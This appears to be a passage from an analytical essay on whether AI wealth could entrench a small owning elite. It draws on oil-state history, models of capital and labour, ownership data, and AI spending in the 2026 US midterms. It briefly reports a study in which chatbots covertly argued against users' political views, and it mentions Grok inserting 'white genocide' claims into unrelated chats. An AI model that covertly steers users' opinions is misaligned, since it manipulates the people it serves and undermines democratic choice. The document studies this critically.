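Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, as stressing that the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. When it found oil in the 1960s, its courts and civil service already worked well, with little corruption, and its press scrutinised the government.

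Parliament could therefore decide how to use the oil before anyone else grew powerful enough to make that decision. In 1972 it founded a state oil company and a separate body to regulate the industry. It also taxed oil companies very heavily, and they stayed. A public fund invests the state's oil income abroad, and since 2001 governments have followed a rule that normally limits what they spend from the fund each year to its expected return. The fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway easily passes the test of whether voters can remove, tax and overrule the powerful.

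Other evidence also suggests that the order of events matters. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries with a weighted average of similar countries that had no oil shock. Oil harmed democracy in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic. Using data on 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found apparent evidence of a curse when they didn't account for earlier institutions that promote democracy. Guyana began pumping oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that the windfall hasn't transformed its politics in the way the resource-curse theory predicts, though it is still early.

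Venezuela shows that established democratic institutions do not always survive in an oil state. It had been a democracy for about forty years when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and some scholars thought oil money had helped keep it one. Chávez and his successor then dismantled most of the checks on their power while oil paid for much of the state. According to Ross (2015), researchers disagree about whether oil stabilises democracies, has no effect on them or harms the poorer ones with weaker institutions.

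Studies of regions and towns are more consistent. In Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States, windfalls tended to keep elected local officials in office longer. In Brazil, candidates for mayor also became less educated, and in mineral-rich parts of India, politicians with criminal records won more often.

The American results are especially relevant because private companies own the oil and coal there, much as private companies own most leading AI systems. Smith and Waldner describe research on US states going back to the late 1920s, which linked oil and coal income to lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. This is a mild version of what the scenarios predict, because voters could still remove a governor who had won by a larger margin.

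Norway is also a much easier test than AI would be. Drago and Laine put oil's share of its state revenue at about 30%, so most of the money still comes from elsewhere, including taxes on people's work and spending. Norwegians also continued to staff the hospitals and serve in the army. Norway's experience shows that an established democracy can control a windfall, but not whether one could do so once citizens had only their votes left to bargain with.

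### Did people get the vote because rulers needed them?

In an older version of the argument, ordinary people gained political rights because rulers feared them or needed them as soldiers. If so, they might lose those rights when machines do the fighting.

Acemoglu and Robinson, whose theory Garfinkel borrowed, explain why an elite that fears revolt might grant the vote instead of just spending more. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but revolts are hard to organise and the danger soon passes, so people know that the elite may then break its promise. Giving them the vote makes the promise more believable, because they can defend their share without another revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said openly that he wanted to prevent a revolution. On this theory, Omanis took a risk when they accepted schools without the vote, although the schools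 did last.

Mass wars seem to have done more than extending the vote to raise taxes on the rich. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, compares tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. It finds that extending the vote had little effect, and that the large increases came with the mass wars of the twentieth century, mainly in countries that mobilised for them. The top rate of American income tax, for example, rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think taxes rose because people argued that if the state conscripted the sons of the poor, it was only fair to tax the rich more heavily. That argument would not apply if a state fought with drones instead of conscripts.

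There are plenty of exceptions, though. Prussia introduced conscription in 1814, yet until 1918 its electoral system gave rich men's votes far more weight than poor men's. The Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history but never held a free national election. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war or a threatened revolution. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many members of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then have to provide public services such as sanitation instead of favours for a few. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found conflict over the distribution of wealth in only slightly more than half of the countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000.

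These exceptions show that rulers' need for people has been neither necessary nor sufficient for political rights, though it has often helped. The theory also explains how people won the vote better than it predicts whether they would lose it. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and many other democracies have since done the same, but none took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers. The top American income tax rate fell from 70% then to 37% now, roughly as Scheve and Stasavage would expect. If that pattern continued, people in an automated country would keep their elections but find it harder to tax the rich, which is close to gradual entrenchment.

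### Where AI differs from oil

Several differences make AI more dangerous than oil. Oil pays for a state, but people still have to run it. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off much of the income that was supposed to make the Shah independent of his subjects, and he fled the country within weeks. Labour-replacing AI could run the oil fields, the ministries and the police. Oil rulers also know that their wells may run dry or the price may collapse, which gives them some reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. Rulers who relied on AI might have less reason to do so, because AI systems would probably keep improving. And people in an oil state can often earn a living in another trade or another country, whereas labour-replacing AI would reduce the value of people's work everywhere.

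Other differences are more encouraging. Most oil dictatorships were not democracies when the money arrived, but the United States, which leads in AI, has had elections and independent courts for more than two centuries. AI could also produce far more wealth than oil ever has, so sharing it would take a smaller fraction of the owners' wealth. The rulers Eibl and Hertog studied shared partly because they could afford to, and an AI elite might share in response to a much weaker threat.

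The effect of private ownership is harder to judge. Andersen and Ross found an oil curse only after governments had taken the profits from private companies, and AI income would go to companies first. A president couldn't spend it until a legislature had taxed it, which gives voters more influence than Omanis had over their sultan. But Norway could tax its oil fields heavily because they couldn't move to another country, whereas AI companies can build their next data centre abroad. A government that depended on their taxes would have to take that threat seriously.

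The history of oil states therefore supports a narrower claim than the intelligence curse. Rulers who are already unaccountable become harder to remove when they get a large income that doesn't depend on their people, and whether they share it depends largely on whom they fear. That is a serious warning for citizens of today's autocracies, where AI might also remove that fear. The record is more reassuring for established democracies, where windfalls have more often protected incumbents than ended free elections. But no democracy has yet had a windfall that also made most of its citizens' work worthless, so oil provides very little evidence about what would happen in that case.

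## Would the income from AI go to a small number of owners?

Unlike most oil money, income from AI would go to companies first. They could pass it on to a few founders, to millions of savers, or to customers through lower prices. A small elite would get most of it only if income moved from workers to the owners of capital, few people owned that capital, and AI companies or their suppliers kept their profits rather than losing them to competition. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, if 90% of a country's income came from machines and every citizen owned an equal share of them, incomes there would be more equal than in any country today.

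### Capital and labour

Economists often describe an economy's output with this formula:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight that capital has in production. The number r measures how easily capital and labour replace each other. If r is 1, a firm can always swap a worker for a fixed amount of machinery. If r is well below zero, extra machines are nearly useless without extra people to run them. When firms pay for capital and labour according to what the last unit of each adds to output, capital's share of income is

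aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

If there is one unit of each and a is 0.4, owners get 40% of income and workers get 60%, roughly the split in rich countries. Now suppose capital per worker increases by a factor of 100.

| | Easy to substitute (r = 0.5) | Hard to substitute (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 21 times higher | 1.7 times higher |
| Capital's share of income | 87% | 0.7% |
| Wages | 4.6 times higher | 2.7 times higher |
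| Return on each unit of capital | 54% lower | over 99.9% lower |

Wages rise in both cases, even though labour's share of income collapses when machines substitute easily for workers. When substitution is hard, the owners have a hundred times as many machines, but their total income falls by 97%. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compare this to desert landowners who dig so many wells that water becomes almost free.

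Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital hasn't easily replaced labour so far, at least in the United States. They conclude that each new machine made workers scarcer and better paid, so the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to think that the rich had been pulling away for centuries just by accumulating capital. But if machines could operate, repair and build other machines, adding more of them wouldn't cause a shortage of workers. Trammell and Patel therefore think Piketty will turn out to be right about the future.

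### Could wages collapse?

With a fixed r, this formula can't show wages falling as capital grows, because it leaves out machines taking over tasks that only people could do before. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need for each. Machines can do every task below a certain point in the ranking, and this point rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so people's labor stays valuable while the tasks machines can't do are enough to employ everyone. But if automation moves faster than the economy builds machines, those tasks can no longer employ everyone. Some people then have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine would earn for the same work.

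Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

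In these simulations, tasks are as hard to substitute for one another as capital and labour are in the hard case above, so wages can collapse even when one kind of work cannot easily replace another. In Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios, the wage ends up at a little over a third of its starting level, while the economy eventually doubles about every four years.

The outlook for wages also depends heavily on other assumptions. If 10% of income goes to the owners of scarce minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the shortage limits how many machines the economy can build. Wages could keep growing despite full automation if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

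Matthew Barnett's estimate is more pessimistic. He gives a one-in-three chance that wages will crash below subsistence level before 2045, which for many people in rich countries would mean losing more than two-thirds of their pay. His estimate also implies very fast automation. Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that put the chance of machines being able to do all human work by 2058 at only 25%, though AI has improved enormously since then.

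Wages would fall below subsistence only if people's work became cheap while the things they need stayed expensive. Robots that could drive cheaply would also make food cheaper to grow and deliver, unless richer buyers bid up the price of land and energy, as *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests they might. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. In that model, average wages end up higher than they were before AGI, even though labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Barnett's one-in-three estimate therefore looks high for such an early date, though a severe shortage of land or energy could push wages that low.

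*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation would probably make most people much better off even though wages would collapse, because they have other income, such as returns on investments. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would need income from somewhere else.

For the intelligence curse, though, labour's share of income matters more than wage levels, because that share limits how much of the government's budget can come from taxes on work.

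### Will people keep paying for other people?

Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks that labour might keep a large share of income. He argues in *What will be scarce?* that as machine-made goods become cheap, people will spend more on things they value because a person provides them. For instance, even if a machine could do nearly all of a doctor's work, patients might still pay a lot for a human to explain the diagnosis and support them.

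When Patel interviewed Imas and Trammell in June 2026, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print by a person than for a unique one by AI. When they were told there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but about the same for the AI one. Imas takes this as a sign that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. But this is weak evidence that people would also prefer humans for plumbing or insurance, and Imas admits that economists don't have the data to say how many jobs involve such a preference.

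Trammell takes the idea seriously too. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which he wrote, gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is now the quantity of machine-made goods per person, and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one, so this assumes a very mild taste for human company. L stays at 1 because the number of people doesn't grow. Human services account for 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10, because by then people have as much as they want of everything machines make.

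He doubts it will happen, because AI will keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Time is also limited, and people who spend an evening at a concert give up the superb entertainment that machines could provide. The rich people who save the most will tend to be those who don't care much for human services, so over time more of the world's spending will reflect their tastes.

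These arguments are strongest over the very long run. For the first few decades, habit, licensing rules and a preference for human teachers and nurses could keep labour's share of income well above zero. Trammell agrees that such preferences will slow the decline.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that capital's growth might stop by itself, because investors buy machines only if the return covers the machines' loss of value plus a reward for waiting. Fast progress makes equipment obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and investors want another 3%, the return has to stay above 33% no matter how many machines exist. In the easy case in the table, a hundredfold increase in capital more than halved the return, so investors might stop buying long before capital grew that much. Capital's share could then settle at 60% or 70%.

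One piece of evidence against this is Patel's observation in the June interview that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. Better models had made the old hardware useful for more valuable work. But the chip shortage may not last, and for decades before it, the value of a given amount of computing fell about as fast as the supply grew.

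Albrecht is right that the owners' rising share of income needn't reach 100%, but owners could become very powerful even if it doesn't. If citizens' work produced only 30% of national income, their government would already have good reason to worry more about investors than about workers.

### Who owns the machines?

Capital is already far more concentrated than wages are. Trammell and Patel give these figures for American households' holdings of listed shares in 2023.

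| Households by wealth | Part of household-owned shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Suppose AI adds $1 trillion a year to the profits that reach US households. There are about 130 million of them, so those in the richest 1% would get an average of about $415,000 each per year, while those in the poorest half would get about $150. Pension accounts and index funds, which hold shares in hundreds of companies, spread the gains, but mostly among people who already have savings.

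Many poorer families own a house instead of shares. Trammell and Patel say a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from automation, because nobody needs it to run computers or build robots, and billionaires won't bid for it. So even families with some wealth could fall behind those who own shares.

Ordinary savers have even less access to the leading AI companies. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Anyone whose index fund holds Microsoft therefore owns a tiny piece of OpenAI. But if the poorest half of American households own 1% of Microsoft, they own only about 0.3% of OpenAI through it. Trammell and Patel pointed out that, at the end of 2025, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's xAI, but an American couldn't do so through an ordinary retirement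 account.

Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by 2025. Trammell and Patel think this is because more of a company's value now comes from secret technology, which small investors can't assess. They expect the trend to continue, but acknowledge that AI could also make such companies easier to value and small savings easier to pool.

### How unequal returns add up

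If richer people's wealth also grows faster, ownership becomes more concentrated every year. Imagine a group that starts with 1% of all wealth, and whose wealth grows faster than everyone else's by g a year. If both compound continuously, the group's share after t years is

0.01e^(gt) / [0.01e^(gt) + 0.99]

| Extra growth each year | Share after 30 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 1.8% | 2.7% |
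| 5 percentage points | 4.3% | 11% |
| 10 percentage points | 17% | 60% |

If a group's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, the gap barely matters within a lifetime, but a gap of ten points gives the group most of the world's wealth in fifty years. Such a gap could come from better investments, since the rich can pay for better advice and get into private companies early. It could also come from different saving habits, which matter more when returns are high. If capital earns 5% a year, the wealth of someone who reinvests all their income from capital grows less than two points a year faster than that of someone who spends a third of it. If capital earns 30%, the difference is ten points.

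Great fortunes have rarely grown like this for long, because heirs divide and waste them, wars and taxes destroy them, and newcomers get rich by starting companies. Trammell and Patel expect these checks to weaken. AI could manage a family trust so that no heir can spend it, and, like Drago and Laine, they expect AI-run start-ups to shut out newcomers. Poorer countries would also stop catching up, because their growth has mostly come from combining underused workers with imported machines.

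Their argument assumes that people keep their property throughout. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows from their assumptions but finds the assumptions absurd. Among the replies he discusses, the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects ideas about property to change amid such abundance. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects AI systems to end up with nearly all the capital because they would understand new kinds of investment better than people do. If Kulveit is right, human owners would benefit only temporarily.

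The economist Tom Holden argued in another reply that inequality in what people consume matters more than inequality in what they own. That view is reasonable for living standards but less so for political power, because a billionaire who lives simply can still buy a newspaper or fund a campaign.

### Would AI companies keep their profits?

Customers will pay a high price for a model only if they can't get one nearly as good for less. Anyone can download an open model and run it without paying its developer, so how much AI companies can charge depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka put this gap at about three months. Epoch AI, a research group where Trammell is head of economics, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months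 on tests whose questions were secret. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the smaller figures may understate the gap.

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on a model that earns $1 billion a month until an open rival catches up, and nothing afterwards. The company loses $3 billion if its lead lasts three months and makes $3 billion if it lasts nine. Real customers don't all switch at once, and the company may release a better model before the rival arrives. But the example suggests that a lead of only a few months would be hard to turn into a lasting fortune.

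Closed models could pull further ahead of open ones if their developers train them directly on users' feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes this as a possible advantage for closed laboratories. It predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive work, and argues that their long-term position depends more on money than on ability. All the estimates of the gap between open and closed models leave out the stronger models that companies haven't released. A company could earn more by using such a model itself, to trade or to design products, than by selling access to it.

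Competition between models might also just move the profits to other companies. Carvalho thought they might go to the makers of popular applications, but chip makers and cloud companies could gain too. Even a free model needs chips, electricity and a data centre to run, so cheap models can make computing more valuable.

High prices for chips encourage companies to build more of them. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns for a time, possibly a long one, and then the same return as other capital once there is enough. Chip owners would therefore need to keep competitors out, perhaps with a government's help, to stay unusually rich for decades. Land and rare minerals can't be manufactured as chips can, but Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources now receive about 5% of world income, which is too little to make them dominant soon.

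If competition works, customers get much of the benefit through lower prices. That would raise living standards for anyone with money to spend, but it wouldn't give them shares in the companies or make the government depend on them again.

### How likely is a small group of owners?

If AI becomes able to replace nearly all paid work, a large shift of income towards capital looks likely, even if human services and obsolete machines keep capital's share below 100%. Ownership is already narrow, with the richest tenth of American households owning 93% of household-held shares. But that tenth is about 13 million households, including many dentists and retired managers, who disagree about politics and couldn't easily act together. Even the richest 1% is 1.3 million households. On their own, the shift towards capital and narrow ownership would produce a large, comfortable class of investors who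 might vote against taxes on capital, but not a group small enough to negotiate with a government.

Most of the income would go to a few hundred people only if their wealth grew much faster than other investors' for decades, or if a few companies kept a monopoly. A gap in annual returns of ten percentage points for fifty years seems unlikely as long as other investors can buy shares in the same companies, though very high returns would make such a gap easier. A lasting monopoly on models also seems unlikely while open models are only months behind. A monopoly on chips is more plausible, and so is a company gaining a large lead because its private AI improves itself, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely either is.

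But power can be more concentrated than income. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, although other investors own most of the company. Similarly, a few founders and executives could decide what the most important AI companies do while millions of shareholders receive the dividends. This kind of control doesn't require a monopoly or fifty years of unequal returns, because it already exists at some large technology companies.

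## Could voters prevent it while elections continue?

A founder who controls an AI company has one vote, the same as anyone who might lose a job to it. If elections still decided who governs, a majority without wages could tax the owners, or break up or nationalize their companies. An elite could therefore entrench itself gradually only if people didn't vote for their own interests or if their votes stopped having much effect.

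### People who don't work already vote

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that retired and unemployed people in rich democracies can vote and that governments broadly look after their interests. She found it hard to see why anyone would roll back rights that many groups spent decades winning.

Pensioners are the best evidence for her view. They earn no wages and can't strike, yet the American government spends more on Social Security, the public pension, than on defence. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed moving part of it into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but neither voted on the plan.

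A majority without wages would have even more to gain from politics than pensioners do. Suppose national income is $100,000 per adult, 80% of it comes from AI, and a tenth of adults receive all the AI income. A 30% tax on AI income, shared equally, would give every adult $24,000 a year, and nine in ten voters would pay none of the tax. A party that promised this should win easily. Even Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth.

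But other people without work have done much worse than pensioners. Cash welfare for poor American families lost about half its real value between 1970 and the mid-1990s, and in 1996 Congress abolished the legal right to it. The recipients were few and often didn't vote, and many voters thought the recipients hadn't earned the money. Pensioners are numerous, vote more than younger people, and can say they paid for their pensions while working.

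People who lost their jobs to AI would be even more numerous, and they too could say that they had worked, though their grandchildren couldn't. Qureshi mentioned a similar worry, from a blog post by Anton Leicht, that a generation after full automation the people in power might start to wonder why they should keep sharing anything. But an elected politician couldn't safely stop sharing while the grandchildren had most of the votes.

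Alaska shows that a majority can lose money it has a strong interest in keeping, even after voting for it. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. After oil revenue collapsed, the governor halved the 2016 dividend to about $1,000. His successor won the 2018 election on a promise to restore the full amount, but in most years since, the legislature has paid far less. The legislators wanted the money for schools and other services, in a state with no income tax, rather than for a small elite.

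### What makes a government obey its voters?

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that votes work because leaders also need their citizens for the economy and the army. Hadshar adds that a state can lock workers up but can't confiscate their ability to work, so they can always threaten a general strike. People who live on state payments have nothing comparable to withhold.

But democracies rarely need a general strike to enforce an election. Governments that lose usually leave because they expect officials, judges and soldiers to stop obeying them. If AI did those jobs, the outcome would depend on whom the AI obeyed. A system that followed the constitution might be more dependable than a frightened general, but one that obeyed the president or its maker could let them ignore the result. Losing the power to strike would be much more dangerous in a country that had also automated its government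 carelessly.

Hadshar doesn't expect the United States to abolish the vote. Her scenario, in which oligarchs hold power while elections still work, could come true only if policy followed the oligarchs' wishes when voters wanted something else. Political scientists have tried to measure how far policy already follows the wishes of rich Americans.

### Whose wishes does American policy follow?

The best-known attempt is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against it. Then they checked whether the government made the change within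 four years.

Gilens and Page found that middle-income support and affluent support both seemed to matter when considered separately. When they considered both alongside interest groups, the estimated effect on policy was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. The estimate for middle-income people was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. A policy change that one in five affluent people favoured happened about 18% of the time, and one that four in five favoured happened about 45% of the time.

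Critics of Gilens and Page replied that affluent and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things, so it is hard to separate their influence. Omar Bashir argued in 2015, partly from simulated data, that Gilens and Page's method could badly underestimate the influence of people in the middle. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien looked only at the 185 questions on which majorities of the rich and the middle disagreed. The rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page's model also explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

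The affluent people in the study were those at the 90th income percentile, with household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012. More than ten million households had at least that much, so the study is weak evidence that a small elite already decides American policy.

Its more important result for AI is that even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the change happened only about 43% of the time. American institutions let many people block a new law, which helps whoever benefits from the existing ones. If AI income grows under today's tax code, AI's owners only need to prevent changes. If Congress had already passed a tax on AI income and a payment funded by it, the owners would have to find the votes to repeal them.

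Gilens and Page also argue that ordinary people often get what they want because richer people happen to want it too. Automation might end that agreement. Most affluent people now live on salaries, as middle-income people do. If AI ended salaries, people with many shares would want very different tax laws from people with none.

### Could AI persuade voters not to tax its owners?

Owners who couldn't block a tax might try to change voters' minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The leading models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale in a single conversation. For one of the models, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with facts and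 evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The experiments give some reason to doubt that the owners of the largest models would have a monopoly on persuasion. Multiplying a model's training computation by ten added only about 1.6 points, and tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one. Training for persuasion raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. An opposition party without much money could use such a model. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that persuasion also had sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions.

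In most of this research, researchers pay people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, some voters' chatbots began quietly arguing against their views of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation, and continued for eight weeks. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved the hypothetical vote by 21 points.

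The stealthy chatbot had little effect largely because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but by the end 40% of users still hadn't seen a mention. Open persuasion works far better on those who take part, but most people won't volunteer. If one voter in twenty had a conversation that moved support by 21 points, overall support would change by about 1 point.

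Clumsier attempts to sway opinion through a chatbot are easy to notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which soon caused a public scandal.

Mass persuasion therefore looks like a weak tool for owners today. The results are less reassuring for a country where people without jobs ask an AI assistant about their benefits every week, because the assistant would have many more chances to persuade them. Velez and colleagues also tested voters, not officials who might rely on AI for economic forecasts. A biased forecast could lead those officials to drop a tax even if voters' views stayed the same.

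### Taxing companies that can leave

Even a government that wanted to tax AI might not be able to collect much. Suppose the AI companies in a country earn B a year, and a tax at rate t drives a fraction mt of that income abroad. The tax raises

tB(1 − mt)

which is highest when t = 1/(2m). If AI income is $10 trillion and m is 1, the best rate is 50%, and the tax raises $2.5 trillion. That would pay each of 250 million adults $10,000 a year. If m is 4, the best rate is only 12.5%, and each adult gets $2,500. Voters can choose the tax rate, but they can't simply vote for a lower m.

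Governments can also lower m by taxing a company's sales to customers in their country, wherever its data centres are. The company could then avoid the tax only by giving up those customers. Carrying out a threat to do that would cost it much more in the United States than in a small country.

Ireland shows how a democracy can come to side with the companies it taxes. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, about €2,700 for every person in the country. The Irish government and Apple both challenged the order in court. They lost in 2024, and Ireland had to accept the money. Ireland had built much of its economy around multinationals attracted by low taxes, and about ten companies pay more than half of its corporation tax.

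Irish elections were free throughout, and most of the main parties supported low corporate taxes because the multinationals also brought well-paid jobs. AI companies that employed almost nobody would offer voters less, so voters might be less patient with them. But a government could depend on an AI company for its air defence as well as its revenue, which would make ministers much more nervous about a dispute. That dependence would also give them a strong reason to take the company over.

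### Surveillance in a country with elections

Voters need to be able to organise between elections as well as vote in them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to control the state. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, argues that advanced AI could push a country out of this corridor in either direction. Surveillance and automated administration could make the state despotic, or private groups with powerful AI could become so capable that the state loses its authority over them.

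A state could become more oppressive without passing any new laws. Police officers and clerks now have to use their judgement, partly because they can't check everything. Suppose a city fines people $500 for marching without a permit, but the police can identify only one marcher in a hundred. The average marcher pays $5. If cameras can identify everyone, each marcher pays $500. The city council never voted for that increase, so its members might not think they had restricted protest.

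*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. China has no competitive elections, so this is evidence of what the technology can do, but not of what voters would allow. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but in 2024 its voters gave the police more freedom to try surveillance technology. Voters worried about crime may well choose to install surveillance cameras, which the next government could then use.

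### The 2026 midterm elections

The American midterms of November 2026 were the first large test of AI money in elections. AI was a prominent issue by then. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with ads about making technology companies accountable. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies, so it had an interest in making the issue look important.

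Much of the AI money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs, with $27.9 million from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules or campaign against the industry. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) says AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, some of which don't have to reveal their donors.

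Leading the Future, the largest industry network, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. It spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost the seat. The Democrats backed by the safety groups won, but most of the Republicans they backed lost. Two populist anti-industry groups targeted ten candidates in the general election, and all of them lost.

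The most expensive fight had come earlier, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First, a network with large backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost even though Public First spent more, but his defeat didn't give Leading the Future a friendlier candidate. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

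Campaign money can influence politicians even when it doesn't change election results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that cryptocurrency groups, whose methods the AI groups copied, spread money across safe seats so they can report an impressive number of wins. Much of their leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. AI groups avoided close races too. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

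Few voters named AI as their top concern, but many said it was a factor in their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, and another in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These answers are compatible, since a person can call AI a major factor and still care most about the cost of living.

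CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and that large majorities told exit pollsters they didn't want one in their community.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI hadn't decided most people's votes, but that the election results had made strong AI legislation much more likely, partly because members of Congress would be less afraid of the industry's money. Any such law would still need President Trump's signature.

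The 2026 midterms are evidence against the scenarios. In Hadshar's story, voters are content and AI companies influence who gets nominated. But in 2026 voters were already angry at the industry, long before AI could do most jobs, and candidates saw an advantage in attacking it. This is the kind of early resistance that Jedlička thought the scenarios left out.

These results are much weaker evidence about a time when most people have no work. Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans in a landslide, so Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the national swing. The owners of AI were also divided. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, on condition that none of it went to elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. Voters therefore had AI money on their side as well as against them. Voters might do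 worse against owners who all opposed the same tax.

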